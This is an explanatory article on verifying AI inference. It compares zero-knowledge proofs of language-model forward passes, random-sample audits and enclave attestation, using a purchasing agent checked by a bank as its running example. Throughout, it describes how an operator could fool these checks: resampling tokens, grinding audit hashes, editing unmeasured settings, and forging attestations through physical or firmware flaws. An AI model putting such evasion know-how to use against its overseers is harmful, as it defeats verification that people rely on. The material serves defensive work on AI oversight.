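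The rows can't be compared directly, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different amounts of text. Even figures for the same system vary. Wang lists 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on a model the size of GPT-2, while Sun and colleagues reported 74 seconds for a model of about that size. For Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues reported 620 seconds, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to training, also describes slowdowns of up to 70 times when other people's programs were running on the same machine.

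### The cost compared with ordinary inference

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Both processed the same texts with Maverick, FlashProve on one H100 and vLLM on eight. Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about 9.3 seconds to prove, which at the ratio of 72 works out to about 0.13 seconds of GPU time for vLLM. An enclave, by contrast, runs the model at close to its normal speed.

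This comparison is with vLLM reading a prompt, which it can do many tokens at a time. Writing a reply takes longer per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for a long reply. Other published ratios also need checking. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, puts the overhead of proving a small network at around 1,000 times. But noze points out that the paper's own timings, 0.008 seconds to run the network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, give a ratio of 75.

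Whether a company can afford this depends on how many answers it has to prove. If an H100 costs three dollars an hour to rent, nine seconds cost less than one cent. The purchasing agent could easily spend that on every invoice. A chat service with a million such requests a day would need 108 GPUs running around the clock just for proofs, and would have to send its customers almost 19 terabytes of proofs a day.

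Maverick appears to be the largest model with a published proving time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek, another large open model, but its abstract gives no timings. Meta released Maverick in April 2025, so it was 19 months old when Anthropic announced FlashProve. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so it is unclear how much larger the strongest commercial models are.

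Gemma 4 31B accepts up to 256,000 tokens, about 250 times FlashProve's limit. Agents need long inputs because the harness keeps adding instructions, tool results and earlier steps to the prompt. Longer inputs make the model's computation harder to prove, because an input ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens in the attention step.

### What a proof of one forward pass leaves out

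A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, producing a score for every token that could come next. A proof of the forward pass does not cover several other steps between the customer's question and the answer.

The first is tokenisation, which turns the text into numbered tokens before the pass and turns the chosen numbers back into text afterwards. A proof might show that token 4,711 had the highest score, but the bank needs the model's vocabulary to know whether that token means "approve" or "reject". If the vocabulary is public, the bank can easily do the conversion itself.

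Omitting random sampling is more serious. Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 98% and "approve" 2%. A provider that controls the random numbers can keep drawing until "approve" comes up, which takes 50 attempts on average. It can then truthfully prove that the model produced those probabilities. FlashProve's standard check prevents this by requiring the highest-scoring token, and Sable prevents it by using the client's nonce.

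A language model writes one token per forward pass, so proving each pass of a long reply separately quickly becomes impractical. zkAgent and DeepProve avoid most of this work by checking the finished text. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent, which can also cover an agent's tool calls, proved a 512-token GPT-2 transcript 767 times faster than zkGPT. zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, which implies almost 44 hours for zkGPT. Verifying zkGPT's proofs would have taken 73 minutes.

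FlashProve normally proves only one token per request, but Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

A proof may also leave the system prompt hidden. NanoZK lets a provider keep the input secret and publish only a commitment to it. For an auditor to check the prompt, the provider would have to show them the full input to compare with the commitment.

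### The proof covers a whole-number version of the model

Companies usually serve the floating-point version of a model, while the proof covers a whole-number version. The two can be equally good on average and still write different replies. Sun and colleagues found that converting LLaMa-2-13B to whole numbers raised its perplexity only from 6.520 to 6.528. But Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 floating-point replies with the whole-number version of Maverick, none matched that version's top choice at every token.

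Small differences add up over a reply. If two versions agree on each token with probability a, independently of the other tokens, they agree on all n tokens with probability aⁿ. At the 86.3% agreement Solberg found, the chance of agreeing on 100 tokens in a row is about 1 in 2.5 million. Even with 99% agreement, a 300-token reply would match only about 5% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows why exact matches are rare. A mismatch is weak evidence of cheating because an honest provider's floating-point replies would fail the same check.

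If the provider serves the whole-number version, the auditor should test that version too, because results for the original may not carry over exactly.

Another approach is to tolerate small differences. FlashProve has an optional rule that accepts some tokens other than the top-scoring one, which weakens the assurance. Suppose the whole-number model gives "approve" a probability of 49% and "reject" 48%. A rule that tolerates a gap of two percentage points would accept either answer, so the provider could pick the one it preferred.

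Proving the floating-point calculation itself would remove the problem, but it is difficult. According to *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), expressing real-valued arithmetic in a finite field takes substantial computation and memory and can reduce precision. Attestable reports proving the non-linear steps in floating point, but it still converts the matrix multiplications to whole numbers.

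### Proving a random sample of responses

A provider can avoid most of the proving work by committing to every response and proving only the ones an auditor picks. For example, the purchasing agent's operator could hash each request with its reply, combine the day's hashes in a Merkle tree, and publish the root every evening. The auditor would then pick 60 responses at random, and the operator would have to prove each one.

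If a share p of the responses is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 5% of responses are false, each random pick has a 95% chance of missing them. All 60 picks miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor catches at least one false response about 95% of the time. The total number of responses hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 60 checks work about as well for ten million responses as for ten thousand. Catching rarer cheating with the same 95% chance takes more checks, 299 if 1% of responses are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

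The calculation assumes that the commitments are binding, because otherwise the operator could replace a false reply after learning that the auditor had picked it. The operator must also be unable to predict which replies the auditor will pick, or it could answer those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. Customers need a way to check that the replies they received are in the tree, since the operator might commit to honest replies that it never sent. The auditor must also count a missing proof as a failure.

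Wang discusses the same problem for audits that check only some of NanoZK's layers, and suggests choosing the layers by hashing the published commitments. This method is risky when the sample is small. In the example above, a cheating operator has a 4.6% chance of escaping detection, so it could change the random numbers in its commitments and recompute the hash until the sample contained no false responses, which would take about 22 attempts on average. It is safer for the auditor to supply a nonce after the operator has published the root.

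*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies random checks to commercial language-model services. The server stores and commits to a few values for each request, which slowed it by less than 1% in tests. A full check takes hundreds of times as long as inference, but the auditor needs it for fewer than one request in 100,000. Even if each check took 500 times as long as inference, checking would add at most 0.5% to the total computing time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a chain of hashes that prevents unchecked responses from being changed later, and notes that the auditor gets a statistical guarantee rather than a proof for every answer.

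An auditor can also check a sample of the computation behind a single response. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals those along a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12 milliseconds. But each check gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and it reveals the weights along the chosen paths.

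Random checks work best against widespread cheating, such as sending many requests to a cheaper model. If the operator falsified one approval among a million responses, 60 checks would have only a 0.006% chance of finding it. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank should ask for a proof of the response that approved it. The operator can produce this proof months later if it has kept the input and the random numbers, and the commitment prevents the operator from substituting a different reply.

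## How does an enclave attest which software is running?

Suppose the company runs its purchasing agent on a server rented from a cloud provider. The bank wants a signed report from the server's enclave as evidence that the agent is running on the harness and weights the audit firm approved.

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program, which its developers had to adapt. Language models usually run in a confidential virtual machine instead. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, a program that runs many virtual machines on one server, can normally read all their memory, but the processor stops it from reading the memory of a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's version, SEV-SNP, can both run existing software with little or no modification.

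### Keys in the chip

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor in the factory, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The bank can check the processor's signature with the chip's public key, and check the certificate with a public key from Intel or AMD. An operator could write a program that imitates an enclave, but as long as the secrets stay inside the chip, the program would have no certified key with which to sign its report.

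When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine keeps in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the processor destroys it when the machine stops. An administrator who reads the memory chips directly sees only encrypted data. Encryption keeps the weights secret, but attestation also requires that the operator be unable to change the software after the processor has recorded it. TDX and SEV-SNP therefore also protect the memory against tampering.

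### Measuring software before it runs

A virtual machine starts in layers. Its firmware loads the operating system's kernel, the kernel starts the basic services, and these start the program that runs the agent. Each layer hashes the next one before giving it control. The hardware hashes the first layer, since no software runs before it.

The hashes go into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. If R is the register's current value and L the next layer, the new value is

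R′ = H(R, H(L)).

If the operator modifies the kernel to hide a change to the payment limit, the firmware hashes the modified kernel and adds the hash to the register before the kernel runs. The kernel can then add further hashes, but it can't restore the register to the approved value without breaking the hash function. Because each value depends on the one before, starting the layers in a different order would also change the final value.

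Weights are data rather than a program, so this process doesn't include them automatically. The approved software has to hash the weights file when loading it and add the hash to the record. The developer can also encrypt the weights and keep the key on a separate server. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a key server releases the key only after the virtual machine has passed attestation. The developer can then run its model on a customer's computers without the customer seeing the weights.

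The measurements describe the software as it was when it started, and it may have changed since. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave allows remote logins, so an administrator could wait until the bank has checked the report, then log in and change the code. The approved software therefore must not allow remote logins or any other way of changing it from outside.

Attesting the running software is easy to get wrong in a modern data centre. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running virtual machine, including a confidential one. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a small kernel module, which the normal startup process measures. The module helps attest the application itself, and a separate service gives the application its secret keys only if the application's hash is on an approved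 list. An administrator who opens a command line can't get the keys that way, and the kernel blocks attempts to copy them out of memory.

### The signed report

To check the purchasing agent, the audit firm sends a nonce to the virtual machine. The software inside, which created a temporary pair of private and public keys at startup, passes the nonce and the public key to the hardware. The hardware puts them in a report with the measurements and the version of the processor's firmware.

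Schambach and colleagues describe an extra signing step on Intel's system. The virtual machine gets its report from a trusted Intel module and passes it to the quoting enclave, another enclave on the same server. This enclave signs the report with a key that Intel's certificates cover. The signed report is called a quote.

The nonce shows that the report is new. The temporary public key lets the bank make sure it is connected to the server that produced the report. Without that key, the operator could run the approved agent on one server and a modified agent on another, forward the auditor's nonce to the first server to get a genuine report, and connect the bank to the second. The nonce and measurements would be correct, but the bank would be talking to the modified agent. With the public key in the report, the bank can set up an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private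 key can complete. That private key exists only in the first server's protected memory, so the second server can't complete the connection.

### Adding the graphics processors

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, which does most of the model's calculations. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. These GPUs can't form an enclave by themselves and need a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA kept the feature in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Rubin's version as the third generation.

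NVIDIA has published only part of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages between the software and an H100. When the GPU starts, it agrees on a shared secret with the driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the GPU. Both sides derive encryption keys from this secret. Data sent to the GPU pass through ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read, so the virtual machine encrypts them first, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own protected memory.

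The GPU also has to prevent the server's administrator from accessing its controls. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the full range of control registers, about four million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that the GPU was hiding nearly all of them. But 1,042 returned other values, and they couldn't find out what most of these registers do because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

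The GPU has its own burned-in key and produces its own signed report. To check it, the verifier does the following:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, which link the key that signed the report to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver might supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
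3. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the records.

This verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine, which lets the GPU start work only after the checks succeed. The bank can rely on the result because the processor's report covers the software that made the checks. The bank therefore has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

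Checking both chips takes little time. Schambach and colleagues attested a TDX virtual machine with an H200 a hundred times, and each attestation took 1.16 seconds on average. They kept the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays and skipped some checks that their test setup didn't support, so a full check by a distant bank would probably take somewhat longer.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, so someone with access to the connections might read or change it. Blackwell can encrypt the traffic, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests that used this encryption.

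### What the verifier checks

Suppose the audit firm has received both reports for the purchasing agent and compares them with its list of approved values. The hashes here are made up and have four characters, while real ones have 64 or more.

| Item | Reported | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's certificates | Valid, from Intel | Valid, from Intel | Pass |
| Nonce | 5e19 | 5e19 | Pass |
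| Processor's firmware version | 12 | 11 or later | Pass |
| Virtual machine's firmware | a41c | a41c | Pass |
| Operating system | 7b02 | 7b02 | Pass |
| Harness | 93fe | c85d | **Fail** |
| Weights | d610 | d610 | Pass |
| GPU's certificates | Valid, from NVIDIA | Valid, from NVIDIA | Pass |
| GPU's firmware | 2f77 | 2f77 | Pass |
| Public key | e0b3 | e0b3, the key used for this connection | Pass |

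The harness doesn't match, so the audit firm rejects the whole report and the bank refuses the agent's payment orders. The company may have raised the payment limit from 5,000 dollars to 50,000, or corrected a spelling mistake in an error message. The audit firm can't tell which from the hash, so it has to examine the new version and, if it approves, add 93fe to its list.

The firmware version is the only item that the verifier checks against a minimum instead of an exact value. Manufacturers fix security flaws by issuing new firmware, and the verifier can reject any processor that still runs a version with a known flaw. Trask and colleagues explain that the version number affects the key that signs the report, so a processor with old firmware can't produce a report that appears to come from an updated one.

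If every item had matched, the bank would know that the approved harness had started with the approved weights. The harness could still contain a mistake the audit firm missed.

### From a hash to source code

The audit firm also needs to know what the program with the hash c85d does. The company could send harmless source code and claim that it has this hash, but the server runs a compiled program, which a compiler produces from the source code and which people find very hard to read. If the audit firm can't confirm that the source code compiles to that program, the report shows only that the server is running the same unknown program every day.

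Attackers exploited this gap in 2020, when they broke into the server on which SolarWinds compiled its network management software and added their own code to the updates. The source code stayed the same, so nobody could have found the change by reading it.

One solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The audit firm can then read the harness's source code, compile it on its own computer, and check that the result has the hash c85d. If the source is public, the bank doesn't have to rely on the audit firm, because anyone can repeat the process, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can report the mismatch.

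Compilers often don't produce identical files by default. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) lists some of the reasons: the compiled program may contain the compilation time or the folder name, or it may depend on the order in which the computer lists its files. Removing all such differences can take years. Debian, a widely used free operating system, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining ones are probably the hardest to reproduce.

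If a developer digitally signs part of a system while building it, outsiders can't recreate that part without the private key, and more engineering may not solve this problem. Trask and colleagues encountered it when they used a Google enclave to run a confidential model test. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the builds because they require Google's private signing keys.

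The processor's firmware is usually closed, so the bank has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer. Trask and colleagues argue that this is less of a risk than it seems, since the same manufacturer already vouches for the signing key. The operator also can't make a special version of the firmware to deceive a particular bank.

#### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the program inside an enclave. In their system, an open-source virtual machine starts in the enclave, downloads the source code, and records a hash of it before running any build instructions. After the virtual machine compiles the program, the hardware signs a statement containing the virtual machine's measurements, the hash of the source code, and the hash of the finished program. Anyone with this statement can see which source code the program came from without compiling it again.

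The build instructions are programs, and an attacker might have written some of them. If malicious instructions could access the recorded hash of the source code, they could replace it with the hash of a harmless version. The system therefore runs the instructions in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, while a separate program outside the sandbox keeps the hash.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to compile five Debian packages that nobody had made reproducible, as well as large projects such as the Linux kernel. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds, and the whole set of builds took 94 minutes instead of 82 (14% longer). A stricter sandbox raised the total to 134 minutes.

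The main advantage for the purchasing agent is that the company can keep its source code private. The audit firm reads the code under a confidentiality agreement and publishes the hash of the version it approved. The bank checks that the signed build statement contains both this hash and c85d. With a reproducible build, the bank would need the source code to check the result itself.

An attestable build requires trust in the maker of the hardware that compiled the program, and in the virtual machine and compiler used. Those also have to be built, so Hugenroth and colleagues recommend reproducible builds for the first virtual machine. They also suggest combining the two methods by compiling a reproducible program in enclaves from three manufacturers. If all three produce the same hash, it can be false only if all three enclaves failed in the same way, so the bank needs to trust only one of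 the manufacturers.

#### Public logs

Even with a trustworthy build, an operator might prepare a special version of the software for one customer. A public log makes this harder to hide. The log is a Merkle tree, and anyone can check that its keeper has only added entries and hasn't removed or changed earlier ones. Hugenroth and colleagues publish their build statements in such a log. The log also helps when somebody discovers a flaw in a compiler or a chip, because users can look up which programs the flaw affected and stop accepting them.

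Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple runs the service on servers with its own chips and records the measurements of each software release in the log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. Apple could still release harmful software, but it would have to list it in the public log.

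Apple also publishes the compiled software for outside researchers to inspect, but has released source code for only some components. For the rest, researchers have to work out what the software does from the compiled code, which is slower and less certain than reading source code.

### The cost in speed

Enclaves slow a model down mainly because they encrypt data sent between chips. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on one server with eight B200s, Blackwell-generation data-centre GPUs. They ran each test with confidential computing on and then off, using the same disks, models and GPUs. They restarted the server between runs because an early test without a restart had shown a loss of 16% when the true figure was 2%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a commercial interest in low figures.

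Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their speed. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. It slowed by 1.5% on four GPUs. On eight GPUs it slowed by 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another, with five runs in each mode per session.

Unsuitable set-ups lost 30 to 40%. For example, the small model Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% on one GPU with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. The server has to copy each new token from the GPU to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but with encryption on, it had to wait for the copy to finish.

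Confidential computing also increases the time each GPU command takes, from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid estimate that vLLM sends about 185 commands for each round of tokens when serving a small model, which should add 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or about 2.27 milliseconds. In their test, confidential computing added 2.28 milliseconds to each round, raising it from 4.51 to 6.79. Serving programs can avoid most of this delay by bundling many commands into one.

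After SGLang was changed to copy tokens in the background, the loss on one GPU fell below 1% in most tests. But these tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, and a larger model spends more time computing each token, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage even without the change. Another single-GPU test gives better evidence for the change, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential computing.

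When several GPUs share the work, the loss also depends on the length of the reply. The GPUs exchange a lot of data at once over the encrypted connections to read a prompt, but much less at each step of writing the reply. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. The purchasing agent reads whole invoices and writes short decisions, so its loss could be closer to 14.4% if its model needs several GPUs.

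Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data. Each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture of experts of similar size. Training the first model with less precise 8-bit numbers raised the slowdown to 24%, because these numbers make the calculations faster but don't reduce the data exchanged.

Other researchers have found larger losses on older chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4 to 8% on the H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer prompts. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divided the difference by the speed of the slower, confidential run. Dividing by the normal speed, as in the Blackwell tests, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

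Schambach and colleagues reported the largest differences in speed, 35 to 63% on an H200. They used an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts and replies of only 128 tokens, and the difference was smallest when the GPU handled 64 requests at once. Their percentages may be relative to the slower run, since the time between tokens rose by 35% in the test where they report a 35% difference in speed. A 35% increase in the time between tokens would mean about 26% fewer tokens per second.

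| Source | GPU | Model | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5 to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | – | 4 to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0%; 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 35 to 63% as reported |

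Most of these results fit Asad and Grunseid's explanation, since small models and short texts leave the GPU little computing to do between encrypted transfers. But none of the other tests in the table used Blackwell, so they don't confirm the 1 to 3% figure. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance, but NVIDIA sells the chips. A company planning to run the purchasing agent in an enclave would do better to test its own model and serving program than to rely on these percentages. Even a 40% loss of performance would be far smaller than the loss from producing a zero-knowledge proof.

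Starting the model takes longer too, because the weights have to cross the encrypted connection to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 gigabytes per second with confidential computing on and 51.6 with it off. At those speeds, 70 gigabytes of weights would take 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. This delay occurs only when the server loads the model, so it matters little for an agent that runs all day.

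## What does each kind of attestation ask the verifier to trust?

If the bank accepts a report from the purchasing agent's enclave, it relies on five assumptions:

1. Only the chip has its signing key, and nobody has stolen the keys with which the maker certifies its chips.
2. The chip maker does not help the operator to cheat.
3. The processor's closed firmware has no flaw that the operator can exploit.
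4. The measured software has no such flaw either.
5. Nobody with physical access to the server has defeated the chip's protections.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank relies on four other things instead: some unproven mathematical assumptions, the equations that describe the model, the code that builds and checks those equations, and the published commitment to the weights.

### The chip maker's keys

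Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can sign a report with any measurements they like, without needing the chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part of enclaves to accept, because a handful of companies create the keys and outsiders can't inspect how they do it.

Trask and colleagues put the same point more favourably, saying that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to deceive a user. For the purchasing agent, it seems safe to assume they won't, because Intel would gain almost nothing by helping one customer hide a changed payment limit and could lose its whole confidential-computing business. The assumption is much less safe between rival states, since a government might pressure a chip maker in its own country.

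An attestation also gives weaker assurance when one company has several roles. In the confidential model test that Trask and colleagues ran, Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. They acknowledge that others had to trust Google more as a result.

### What the makers promise

In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) trusts only its own chip, the small security processor inside it, and the software in the virtual machine. It assumes that everything else is malicious and may be working together, including the hypervisor, the startup firmware on the motherboard, and other customers' virtual machines. For TDX, Intel similarly trusts the processor, some Intel-signed code, and the quoting enclave, but not the server's administrator.

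Both makers therefore promise protection against an operator who controls all the ordinary software on the server, though AMD's white paper presents its protections as goals rather than guarantees.

The exclusions matter as much as the promises:

- **Physical attacks.** AMD excludes attacks on the memory of a running machine, which it described in 2020 as very complex and demanding a lot of resources. Intel states in its TDX white paper that the technology does not defend against one class of physical attack on memory.
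- **Side channels.** These are clues such as timing or patterns of memory use, from which an outsider can infer secret data. In April 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could learn sensitive data from TDX machines in this way. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that the software inside the enclave protect itself, and AMD's *TDXRay* calls the same techniques out of scope.
- **Availability.** An operator can always refuse to run the virtual machine, so the bank has to treat a missing report as a failed check.

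Side channels mainly threaten secrecy. An operator who learns part of an invoice from memory access patterns hasn't changed the agent's answer. But an operator who learns a signing key may be able to use it to produce false evidence.

NVIDIA's guarantee depends on the other two companies, because its GPUs use the processor's confidential virtual machine as their anchor of trust. SecurityWeek quotes researchers who found that breaking the processor's protection also breaks the GPU's attestation. The bank therefore can't rely on the GPU's report to make up for a compromised processor.

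### Physical access

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the attestation of current Intel and AMD server chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements but still received "UpToDate", Intel's highest status. A verifier that compared the measurements with its own list would have rejected that report, but an attacker who can forge measurements can also forge the approved values and pass every check.

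Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and the forum post reports that AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves should withstand. The makers' documents support their account of what they promised, but buyers could easily have expected more. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three chip makers emphasise that enclaves suit servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. Even RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from a research institute, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

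How much this matters to the bank depends on who has physical access to the server. The company rents its machine from a cloud provider, so the company's staff can't touch it. The provider has locked cages and cameras, and no interest in invoice 318. If the company moved the agent to a server in its basement, its staff would have both the motive and the access to tamper with it, and the report would be much weaker evidence even though it would look the same.

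#### Which machine signed the report?

A report identifies the software and shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but it doesn't show where the chip is. An attacker could compromise one genuine machine at home and redirect the bank's connection to it. Putting a public key in the report does not fully solve this problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented redirection to a compromised machine. An IETF group is working on a standard for such connections, and its work includes checking the protocol mathematically (formal verification).

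Meta said in 2025 that its WhatsApp system had extra protections that would stop physical attackers from impersonating its servers, but SC Media lists that system among those vulnerable to redirection. As a partial remedy, the cloud provider could give the bank a list of the chips in its guarded data centres. Each AMD chip signs with its own key, so the bank could reject reports from chips not on the list, but it would have to trust the provider's list.

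#### Changes by late 2026

The makers have not extended their promises to cover physical attacks in general. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD fixed it anyway as an extra layer of defence.

In September 2026, researchers disclosed another physical attack, which let them forge attestations on Intel TDX and had a more limited effect on AMD's chips. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the flaw cannot be fixed with a simple software patch and that both companies again called the attack out of scope. Intel offers an optional memory-protection mode on its newer Xeon processors, but recommends it against only one type of physical attack.

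In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX, its older enclave technology, after the coming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* says that Intel plans better attestation and quantum-resistant cryptography for TDX but has given no dates. Until new hardware arrives, the bank must trust whoever guards the server.

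### Closed firmware

The third assumption is that the maker's code is sound. Outsiders have examined parts of it. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* says Google's review of TDX 1.5 found five vulnerabilities, all since patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. But Google did not have access to the source code of one component, MCHECK. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel acknowledged that all three components under review depended on MCHECK, which was again out of scope. The reviews are useful evidence about the code they covered, but the verifier still has to trust MCHECK, which that code depends on.

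Flaws in this layer can be as serious as physical attacks, and an operator can exploit some of them through software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. AMD fixed it with new firmware. In August, Intel (2026) issued updates for high-severity flaws in its TDX module. Unlike the physical attacks, these flaws violate protections the makers promised, and the makers repair them.

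### Rejecting outdated firmware and revoked keys

A repair only helps the bank if the bank can tell which servers have it. AMD's earlier enclaves reported their own firmware version, so the bank had to trust old firmware to report it correctly. In SEV-SNP, the chip makes its signing key by hashing a factory secret with the version numbers, so old firmware can't sign with a newer version's key.

The verifier sets a minimum version and raises it when the maker announces a flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the notice for the ETH Zurich flaw, gives the new minimums. For the EPYC 9005 series, the relevant version number must be at least 5. An audit firm that left its minimum at 4 would still accept validly signed reports from vulnerable servers.

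A weakness of this method is that public notices can appear months after a fix. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD released the fix for this series on 26 November but didn't publish the notice until 14 April 2026. A bank that relied on public notices had no reason to raise its minimum for almost five months after the fix was released.

Checking a version number may not be enough either. AMD disclosed a physical flaw in August 2026 and gives no minimum version for it. Instead, AMD tells customers to look for a particular bit in the platform information, so the audit firm has to add a separate check. The verifier's own program can also be at fault. Intel (2026) corrected its library for checking TDX reports because the library could return too little detail for a customer to judge the server's security.

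If a key has leaked, the maker can revoke its certificate by adding it to a signed public list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The audit firm needs a recent copy of the list for each check and should refuse the report if it can't get one, since an operator might block the download. But revocation works only for leaks the maker knows about, and someone who extracts a key from a chip has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

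Cloud providers may also move a virtual machine to another server to balance their load after the bank has checked it. On AMD's system, a separate program called a migration agent decides where the machine may go, and the attestation report shows whether the machine has one. The audit firm can insist that there is none, or examine the agent like any other trusted software. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposes small design changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable server.

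### The measured software

The fourth assumption, about the software that the audit firm approved, fails if the harness or operating system has a bug that lets the operator take control after startup, or if the measurements leave something out. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurements perhaps the most likely failure of all, since an operator can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's system by the security company Trail of Bits, which emphasised settings that the measurements did not cover.

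If the purchasing agent reads its payment limit from a setting outside the measured files, the operator can raise the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 and restart the agent, and every hash will still match.

Two different models can have the same weight hash if the software hashes only the numbers in the weights. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 can fill a matrix with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns, and these matrices compute different things. The hash has to cover the shape and order of the weights as well. Commitments for zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem.

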